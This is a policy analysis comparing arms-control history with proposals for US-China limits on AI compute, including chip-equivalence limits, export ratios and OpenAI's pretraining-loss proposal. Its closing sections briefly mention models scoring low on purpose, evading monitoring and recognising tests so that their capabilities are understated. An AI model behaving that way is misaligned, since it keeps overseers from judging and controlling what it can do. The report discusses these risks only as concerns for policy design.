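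Another defense of the agreement in the notes is that the gap would have grown without its freeze, because the Soviet Union was still adding launchers and the United States had no plans to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) points out that this argument ignores, by design, how the forces compared when the talks began. A critic could say that the agreement rewarded the same Soviet build-up that an American negotiator could claim to have stopped.

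Congress approved the agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972). An amendment by Senator Henry Jackson urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. At a later briefing reproduced by CVCE (2003), an American official still denied that the government had agreed to "numerical inferiority".

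At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal totals. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each country could have 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. The new total included heavy bombers, which made equality easier to reach. Adding the earlier bomber figures to the launcher totals gives about 2,290 for the United States and 2,550 for the Soviet Union, which reduces the Soviet lead from 38 to about 12 per cent. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates and the Soviet figure includes tankers, but it shows how much the gap depends on which weapons are counted.

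A new list also created disputes. According to a memo in the Ford Presidential Library, officials considered postponing decisions on cruise missiles and on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range was in doubt. The Soviet Union wanted to count American aircraft based near its territory. The equal limit also didn't stop either side from arming. General George Brown, America's most senior military officer, favoured building up American forces within the limit, according to Papers Past's *U.S. view of Vladivostok*.

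### Launchers and throw-weight

Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its target, including its warheads. Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones, so a limit on launchers gave the Soviet Union more throw-weight as well as more missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes an American argument from the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would also have more throw-weight left after an exchange of strikes. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet force at as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The United States still had more strategic warheads in total, and its forces were more likely to survive an attack.

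A launcher limit resembles a chip limit because it counts a missile with one warhead the same as a missile with ten. Throw-weight is closer to a chip's peak speed. A country needs MIRV technology to turn throw-weight into warheads, just as a developer needs good software to turn peak speed into training. In 1972 the Soviet Union had heavy missiles but no MIRVs yet. Once it had MIRVs, the extra launchers it had been allowed while behind became an advantage. China could gain a similar advantage if it were allowed more chips to make up for Huawei's poor software and the software later improved.

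### Centrifuges and separative work in 2015

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Newer models do more of this work, so a limit on the number of machines means little without the model. Engineers measure the output in separative work units (SWU), calculated from the masses and purities of the uranium:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

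V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and feed. The small letters p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb. Making that amount from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

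Iran's oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, does about one SWU a year. The deal, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, limited enrichment capacity at the Natanz plant to 5,060 IR-1s for ten years. Those centrifuges would need about 13 months to do 5,400 SWU, while the same number with five times the output would need about 11 weeks. The deal also limited Iran's uranium stockpile, because Iran could finish sooner by starting with partly enriched uranium.

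Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the IR-1 centrifuge had a role similar to the H100's in a limit on H100-equivalents, but Iran could not exchange its allowance for fewer machines of a better model. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to 6,104, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). Inspectors monitored the surplus machines in storage.

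In exchange, Iran got relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* ended seven earlier resolutions once the IAEA had reported on Iran's compliance. The limits were also temporary. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran could begin making a limited number of advanced centrifuges after eight years and install them after ten. Its supreme leader wanted a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, nearly 40 times that of the permitted IR-1s. In *Iran's Long Term Enrichment Plan* (2016), the Institute for Science and International Security criticised the decision to keep much of Iran's expansion plan secret.

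The deal broke down before most of that growth could begin. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Having a precise unit did not prevent the breakdown, because the sides were not disputing how much an IR-1 could enrich.

SWU is a better conversion factor than H100e, because a thousand SWU can produce the same uranium whether the centrifuges are old or new, while two clusters with the same H100e may train at very different speeds. The Iran deal is also weak evidence that two rivals could agree on conversion factors, since it limited only Iran's centrifuges.

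### Equal end points in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,500 miles. To reach the same limit, the Soviet Union had to eliminate 1,846 missiles, more than twice the United States' 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

Once both sides agreed to a limit of zero, they also no longer needed a conversion factor or had to choose between counting launchers and counting warheads. In 1985 the United States had proposed a limit of 140 launchers in Europe for each side. At Reykjavik in 1986, according to the U.S. Defense Department, both leaders favoured a limit of 100 warheads each worldwide.

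The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, doubted that his country should spend so much on its military when the economy was in trouble, according to Brookings (2016). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also let him remove the threat of American missiles in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory. The treaty lasted until 2019. Washington had raised concerns about Russian violations since at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

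Banning chips in both countries would be impractical because both economies use them, but the parties could ban a particular activity, such as training runs above a certain size. They would still need to agree on how to measure size. A limit of zero would lose its advantage if only one side were able to carry out the banned runs.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to the White House fact sheet at the American Presidency Project. A modern tank counted the same as an old one. *CFE Treaty* judges that the limits forced steep Soviet cuts but barely affected NATO, and that this would have been inconceivable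 if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

Whether CFE's limits were equal also depended on which countries belonged to each side. Before the treaty was signed, Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* warned that the Soviet Union would still have 13,500 tanks in Europe, compared with 5,000 for Germany and about 1,000 for Britain. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and eight successor states divided the Soviet allowance in 1992. NATO later expanded eastwards, and the forces in Europe no longer matched the treaty's balance between two alliances. A compute treaty would face a similar problem if it set equal American and Chinese totals without specifying whether they included clusters in allied countries.

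### Substitution toward uncounted quality

The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers. Each cruiser only had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches. U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating a new type of ship built to exactly those limits. By 1925, the leading navies were putting as much speed and striking power as possible into the class, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past that warned of a new race.

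In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May recalls how the political scientist Hedley Bull warned the SALT negotiators. Bull argued that limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and that limits on intercontinental missiles could likewise stimulate work on other weapons. The Washington treaty did limit carrier tonnage, but navies had few carriers in 1922 and could build many more before reaching the limit. The treaty also let each country convert two surplus capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

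The later agreements left different gaps. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, which both countries were adding. The Iran deal restricted research on advanced centrifuges for only eight years. The CFE treaty covered territory only as far east as the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved equipment beyond them before the treaty was signed. The closest parallel to the CFE gap for chips is a Chinese company renting a cluster in Malaysia, which a limit on sites inside China would miss.

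Developers would exploit similar gaps in any compute limit, for example by putting more silicon in each package or improving their algorithms. A treaty could close some of these gaps by counting more things, but companies' secret algorithms would be hard to count.

The Washington treaty limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, in addition to limiting total tonnage. It also barred most navies from upgrading the main guns and side armour of existing ships. A treaty on AI could similarly address unequal chip efficiency by limiting the speed of each chip, but the compute proposals have not adopted such a limit.

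Suppose each country could have 100,000 chips, none with more total processing performance (TPP) than an H100. An American cluster at this limit would have about twice the TPP of a cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, compared with 6.7 times if it used B300s. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 would roughly reach the per-chip limit, closing most of the remaining gap. But American companies would have to give up their B300s, and the US government would probably see little reason to agree. Designers in both countries would also build chips up to the limit, as navies did with cruisers and Nvidia did with the chips it made for China under US export rules.

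### Differences between chips and warships

Warships and missile silos changed in quality more slowly than chips do. The Washington treaty normally required a country to keep a capital ship for 20 years before replacing it, and the parties planned to review the treaty for technical changes after eight years. Nvidia's Rubin has 2.6 times the peak 4-bit speed of its predecessor, the B300. That increase, in one generation of chips, is larger than the 1.7-fold difference between the American and Japanese tonnage limits.

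The treaty had no inspectors. Each country reported the size of its ships and the dates it laid their keels and completed them, and battleships under construction were hard to hide from rivals. In 1972, the United States wanted to ban land-mobile ICBM launchers because they would be hard to verify, but it had to settle for a declaration of its own position (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Chips are much easier to move than missiles. Under the INF Treaty, rivals accepted inspections inside each other's territory, but the inspectors were looking for missiles that neither side was supposed to have. Inspectors of a compute limit would have to distinguish permitted chips from undeclared ones.

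Civilian use makes the problem harder. The Washington treaty barred countries from preparing merchant ships for war in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Turning a merchant ship into a warship took visible work and produced a poor warship, but a data centre that serves customers can switch to training a model without changes to the building.

The 1972 bargain also depended on each side leading in something different. The Soviet Union had more launchers and throw-weight, while the United States had more warheads and could add them without exceeding its launcher limit. Nvidia's B300 beats the Ascend 950DT in both speed and memory bandwidth, so China would have no comparable advantage under a chip limit. China's strength in electricity supply wouldn't let it add computing power once it reached the limit. Compensation for China would have to be a larger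 allowance or a concession on something other than chips, like the freeze on American and British bases in the Pacific that Japan received in 1922.

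## Whether Washington and Beijing could accept an unequal threshold

The United States and China launched a new dialogue on AI in autumn 2026. Accounts of that autumn's two summits mention a channel for AI incidents and an understanding about military decisions, but no limit on chips, power or training compute. If negotiators take up a threshold, it will have to satisfy an American government that wants to keep its lead and a Chinese government that objects to the chip controls protecting that lead.

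### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as candid and constructive. A few days after the talks, President Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump in Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents.

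ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House had said the two sides agreed to use the American term. The governments can hold talks under different names, but a compute limit would require them to publish the same definitions of a chip and an operation.

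The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz says it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The dialogue was under way by 11 November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

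Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described a more specific understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". Both governments could accept this understanding easily because it doesn't affect how much computing power either may build.

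Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December, when they are expected to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

### What each government wants

Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that American AI companies must keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Trump said on the day of the summit that he opposed strong regulation of AI. A compute ceiling would therefore conflict with his stated policy even if China accepted the same limit.

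Congress is moving towards tighter chip controls. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects legislation on them to win bipartisan support in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). Nanos and colleagues expect two bills, RASA and MATCH. RASA, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the chip controls to computing power rented through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026.

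American companies want to slow AI development and stay ahead of China. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If only American companies slowed down, they would use up the lead that Anthropic wanted to protect in May. The two positions are compatible only if China slows down too, or if the lead is large enough that American companies can give up some of it.

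In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects American policymakers to soon try to control the speed of AI progress, but says there is no agreement on what this "pacing" would involve. Until there is, American negotiators will have no domestic limit to offer China as a model.

China's public position, set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, is that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. On 17 November 2026 its Commerce Ministry said it "firmly opposed" the new American rule on remote access to chips, arguing that the rule disrupted normal trade and global supply chains. Xi takes AI risk more seriously than Trump does, at least in public. At the Washington summit Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

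LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites discussions in Chinese policy circles as a sign that the Chinese government may be considering compute thresholds. These would be domestic rules, and Beijing would find it easier to accept a limit it chose for its own companies than one it negotiated with Washington.

Chinese experts have reasons to be wary of the American proposals. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares to the public, which led some observers to connect the two. Anthropic also hadn't slowed down. Chan and Huamani report an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

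The telecoms expert Xiang Ligang told Tao of the state-run *Global Times* that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time". He added that a system can gain computing power by adding chips. A limit on the number of chips or on electricity would block this remedy, so Beijing would have more reason to oppose those two limits than a limit on total computing power.

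Any agreement would also need approval at home. A US treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. A president can instead ask both houses for a simple majority, as Richard Nixon did for the 1972 missile agreement, or make a political commitment alone, as Barack Obama did with the Iran deal. Obama's successor abandoned that deal, so Chinese leaders have to consider whether a later president would keep an American promise. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it is unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leaders have negotiated.

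The table compares five designs that negotiators could consider. The fourth uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training.

| Design | Who gains most | What someone must verify | If the chip gap changes | Hardest to defend in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same limit in H100e for each cluster | China, if the limit is below the size of the largest American sites | type and number of chips at each site | new chips need new conversion factors | Washington |
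| Different chip limits for each country | the country whose chips improve faster | the same, including imported chips | the limits need renegotiating | the capital with the lower limit |
| A ceiling paired with chip sales | China, if it gets better chips than it can make | China's total computing power | sales rise or fall | both |
| A limit on pretraining loss or capability | the country that is behind | the models and how developers trained them | the limit stays the same | both |
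| A trigger declared by one state | the state with better intelligence | only what that state can observe | the state can revise it alone | the rival capital |

### The same limit for each cluster

A limit in H100e could apply to a whole country or to each cluster. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. If the lead is tenfold, setting the same national limit for both countries at half the American total would restrain only the United States, because the limit would be five times what China has. It would restrain China only if it were below a tenth of the American total.

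An equal limit for each cluster would be easier to accept. China would have the same number in the treaty as the United States, and the United States could keep its overall lead by having more clusters. A limit of 100,000 H100e would still require the United States to make the immediate cuts, because at least three American sites exceed it and Huawei's Horinger campus doesn't. A limit of one million H100e would require only small cuts at the largest sites, but it would stop them from growing, which would constrain American companies long before Chinese ones.

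American developers could still do more research than Chinese ones by running experiments on many clusters at once. They might also link clusters to train a single model, so the treaty would have to count linked data centres as one, as the US export rule of November 2026 does.

The limit could stay the same as chips improved, as long as each chip had its own conversion factor. Inspectors would need access to the buildings housing the chips, and owners of smuggled Nvidia chips would probably need protection from prosecution. That amnesty would be hard to defend in Congress, where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was due to appear before two committees in December amid concern about smuggling.

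Beijing could easily defend such a limit as recognition of its equal rights. An American president would have to explain why American companies should dismantle working data centres while Chinese companies kept expanding theirs. The best answer is that the United States would still have about ten times as much total computing power as China, but repeating this too often would make the treaty harder to defend in Beijing.

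### Different numbers for each country

Negotiators could also allow China more chips to make up for their lower speed. At 4-bit precision, 100,000 B300s have about the same peak speed as 670,000 Ascend 950DTs, so these could be the two limits. But the numbers would soon be wrong:

| Chips in use | American cluster | Chinese cluster | Faster cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the parties sign | 100,000 B300s | 670,000 Ascend 950DTs | equal |
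| If only the American side upgrades | 100,000 Rubins | 670,000 Ascend 950DTs | American, by 2.6 times |
| If only the Chinese side upgrades | 100,000 B300s | 670,000 Ascend 960s | Chinese, by 2 times |
| If both upgrade | 100,000 Rubins | 670,000 Ascend 960s | American, by 1.3 times |

The parties could review the limits every year, but the country that had gained since the last review would have a reason to delay the next one. A ban on chip upgrades would prevent such gains, but both countries' chipmakers would oppose it.

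An unequal threshold would be hard to explain to American voters, even if the numbers were accurate. Congress disliked the Soviet Union's larger number of missile launchers in 1972, although the United States had more warheads, and a treaty that allowed China 6.7 times as many chips would draw the same complaint. Huawei probably couldn't make 670,000 950DTs for one cluster any time soon, so at first the United States would be conceding a right China couldn't use. That would make the treaty easier to defend in Washington, but Beijing would value the concession less.

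The limits could instead allow the United States more H100e than China, which would fit Bessent's aim of keeping the lead. China would then have to accept in writing being allowed less computing power than the United States, contrary to its principle of equal rights. A fixed date for moving to equal limits would make this easier to defend in Beijing, but Congress would then know exactly when the American lead had to end.

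### A ceiling paired with chip sales

An AI Frontiers article proposes that the United States base its chip exports on the ratio of the two countries' total computing power. Under the rules of January 2026, China may buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which could allow as many as two million sales. The article calls this too generous and suggests a target of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the present ratio. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that would allow exports only while the United States had at least 10 times as much data-centre computing power as China.

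How much difference the target makes depends on the two totals, which are uncertain. Suppose that the United States had 15 million H100e and China had 1.5 million:

| Change in China's computing power | China's total | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million H100e | 10 to 1 |
| 375,000 H200s | 1.9 million | 8 to 1 |
| The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 2.1 million | 7.1 to 1 |
| One million smuggled H100e that analysts had missed | 2.5 million | 6 to 1 |
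| Two million H200s | 3.5 million | 4.3 to 1 |

On these numbers, the stock in Hong Kong alone would take the ratio below the target. Undetected smuggling would matter even more, because Washington would keep approving sales after the real ratio had fallen too far. Present estimates are also too imprecise for Moolenaar's rule, under which exports would be legal if the true ratio were 12 to 1 and illegal if it were 9 to 1.

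Moolenaar would have US intelligence agencies estimate the ratio every year. AI Frontiers doubts that they are suited to this kind of commercial work, and warns that one mistake could affect a year of orders. Estimates differ even on Huawei's output. The Trump administration estimated that the company could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

A ratio also wouldn't limit the two countries' total computing power, because both could double theirs without changing it. As long as Washington used the ratio to decide how many chips to sell China, every two 950DTs that Huawei made would reduce the permitted sales by about one H200. Chinese developers would therefore gain little from a larger domestic supply until Huawei could make enough chips to take China past the ratio without imports.

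AI Frontiers describes an export policy that Washington could adopt alone. The policy could become a deal between the two countries if China accepted a compute ceiling measured in H100e, with inspections, and the United States agreed to sell it chips up to that ceiling. This would reduce the efficiency gap, because Chinese developers could fill their allowance with chips that do more work per watt. It would also help inspectors, who could trace chips that Nvidia had sold openly.

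China may not want the chips on offer. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for H200s, and Beijing hasn't approved large-scale imports. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that domestic chips are catching up with the H200 at running finished models. AI Frontiers would limit sales to chips that only match China's best widely available ones, which would rule out the H200 and make the offer even less attractive. Selling B300s would be a real concession, but the White House adviser Kevin Hassett has said that sales of next-generation advanced chips will face stricter procedures.

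Relief from the controls on manufacturing equipment would be worth more to Beijing. Xiang names the most advanced lithography machines as China's remaining bottleneck. Washington has good reason to refuse, because it could quickly stop selling chips if China broke the agreement, but lithography machines already delivered would go on making chips for years. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that the controls may speed up the development of an independent Chinese chip industry, a risk that matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to have its main effects. If so, Washington has more to gain by trading its controls early, while they still hold China back.

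### Limits on pretraining loss and capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on what models have learned instead of on the hardware that trained them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by how well their models predict text after pre-training. For a text of N tokens, the usual measures are:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

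perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the real text, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. This corresponds to a loss, or log-perplexity, of 0.69.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the whole field will adopt such limits.

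The proposal is for companies, but it would solve the problem of unequal chips if governments adopted it. A model's loss is the same whether a developer trained it on 100,000 B300s or 440,000 Ascend 950DTs. The country with weaker chips would take longer to reach the limit, but it wouldn't need a larger allowance or a conversion factor. Leading American developers would have to stop first, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up.

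The parties would need a new common unit for measuring loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software divides text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models have the same total loss of 700 on a text, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Dividing the total by the number of characters would correct this, but the choice of text would still matter. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code. A model trained mostly on Chinese would probably predict English text less well than an equally capable American model, so it would have more room under a limit measured on English text.

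Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports with figures. The first is that loss doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

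OpenAI's history supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the measured loss worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. They think auditors would notice such an obvious trick, but auditors would have to read the training data and algorithms to catch subtler ones. Under a treaty, auditors would have to see the trade secrets of both DeepSeek and OpenAI, and each government would worry that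 the other's inspectors were there to learn those secrets.

The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended behaviour. This shift would also reduce Chinese developers' disadvantage per chip, because reinforcement learning often depends on memory bandwidth, in which Huawei's chips are closest to Nvidia's. Nvidia would still make far more chips than Huawei.

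A loss limit may also need frequent revision. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. Crossing Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, much less time than two governments would need to negotiate the next limit. The trend is uncertain because OpenAI's test uses a small amount of text.

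Better algorithms would keep accumulating while developers waited at the limit. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the agreement could use them to advance very quickly, and that others could steal them. They still think the limit would be worthwhile, because it would delay progress and developers could add further rules later. Between two rival states, these unused algorithms would be more dangerous, because each side would know that the other could leave the treaty and advance rapidly within weeks.

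Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A limit on these capabilities would address the danger more directly than any limit on chips. But it would depend on honest tests, and developers subject to it would want their models to score low. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a low score might understate what a model can do.

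Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes one way to get better evidence: the company plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Beijing and Washington could each defend a common safety standard more easily than an unequal number of chips, but neither is likely to give the other's evaluators that much access soon. It would be strange for the United States to open its most secret models to China while it is still tightening controls on chips.

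### Triggers declared by one side

A trigger would avoid most of these problems because a state can declare one without a treaty or its rival's agreement. An American president could announce that the United States would respond to any Chinese cluster above a certain size, and could change that threshold as chips improved. But frequent changes would make the threat less credible, since a Chinese developer might expect the threshold to change again.

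A trigger favours the country that can see more of its rival's computing power. A trigger based on electricity would favour the United States, because China's weaker chips make its sites easier to detect. A trigger measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) would require American analysts to know which chips a site contained.

The new incident channel could reduce the risk of a mistake. If American analysts couldn't tell whether a large Chinese site held Huawei's chips or Nvidia's, they could use the channel to ask China. China might not answer, or might lie, but it could offer evidence if it wanted to avoid an attack. The two governments would first have to agree that the channel covers large clusters, and they haven't yet said what counts as an incident.

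An American president could defend a trigger at home as protecting the country without restricting American companies. China's government could hardly admit to obeying it after its Commerce Ministry condemned even a licensing rule as interference in normal trade. Beijing might still keep its clusters below the threshold if it believed the threat, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the trigger had worked or Huawei had run out of chips.
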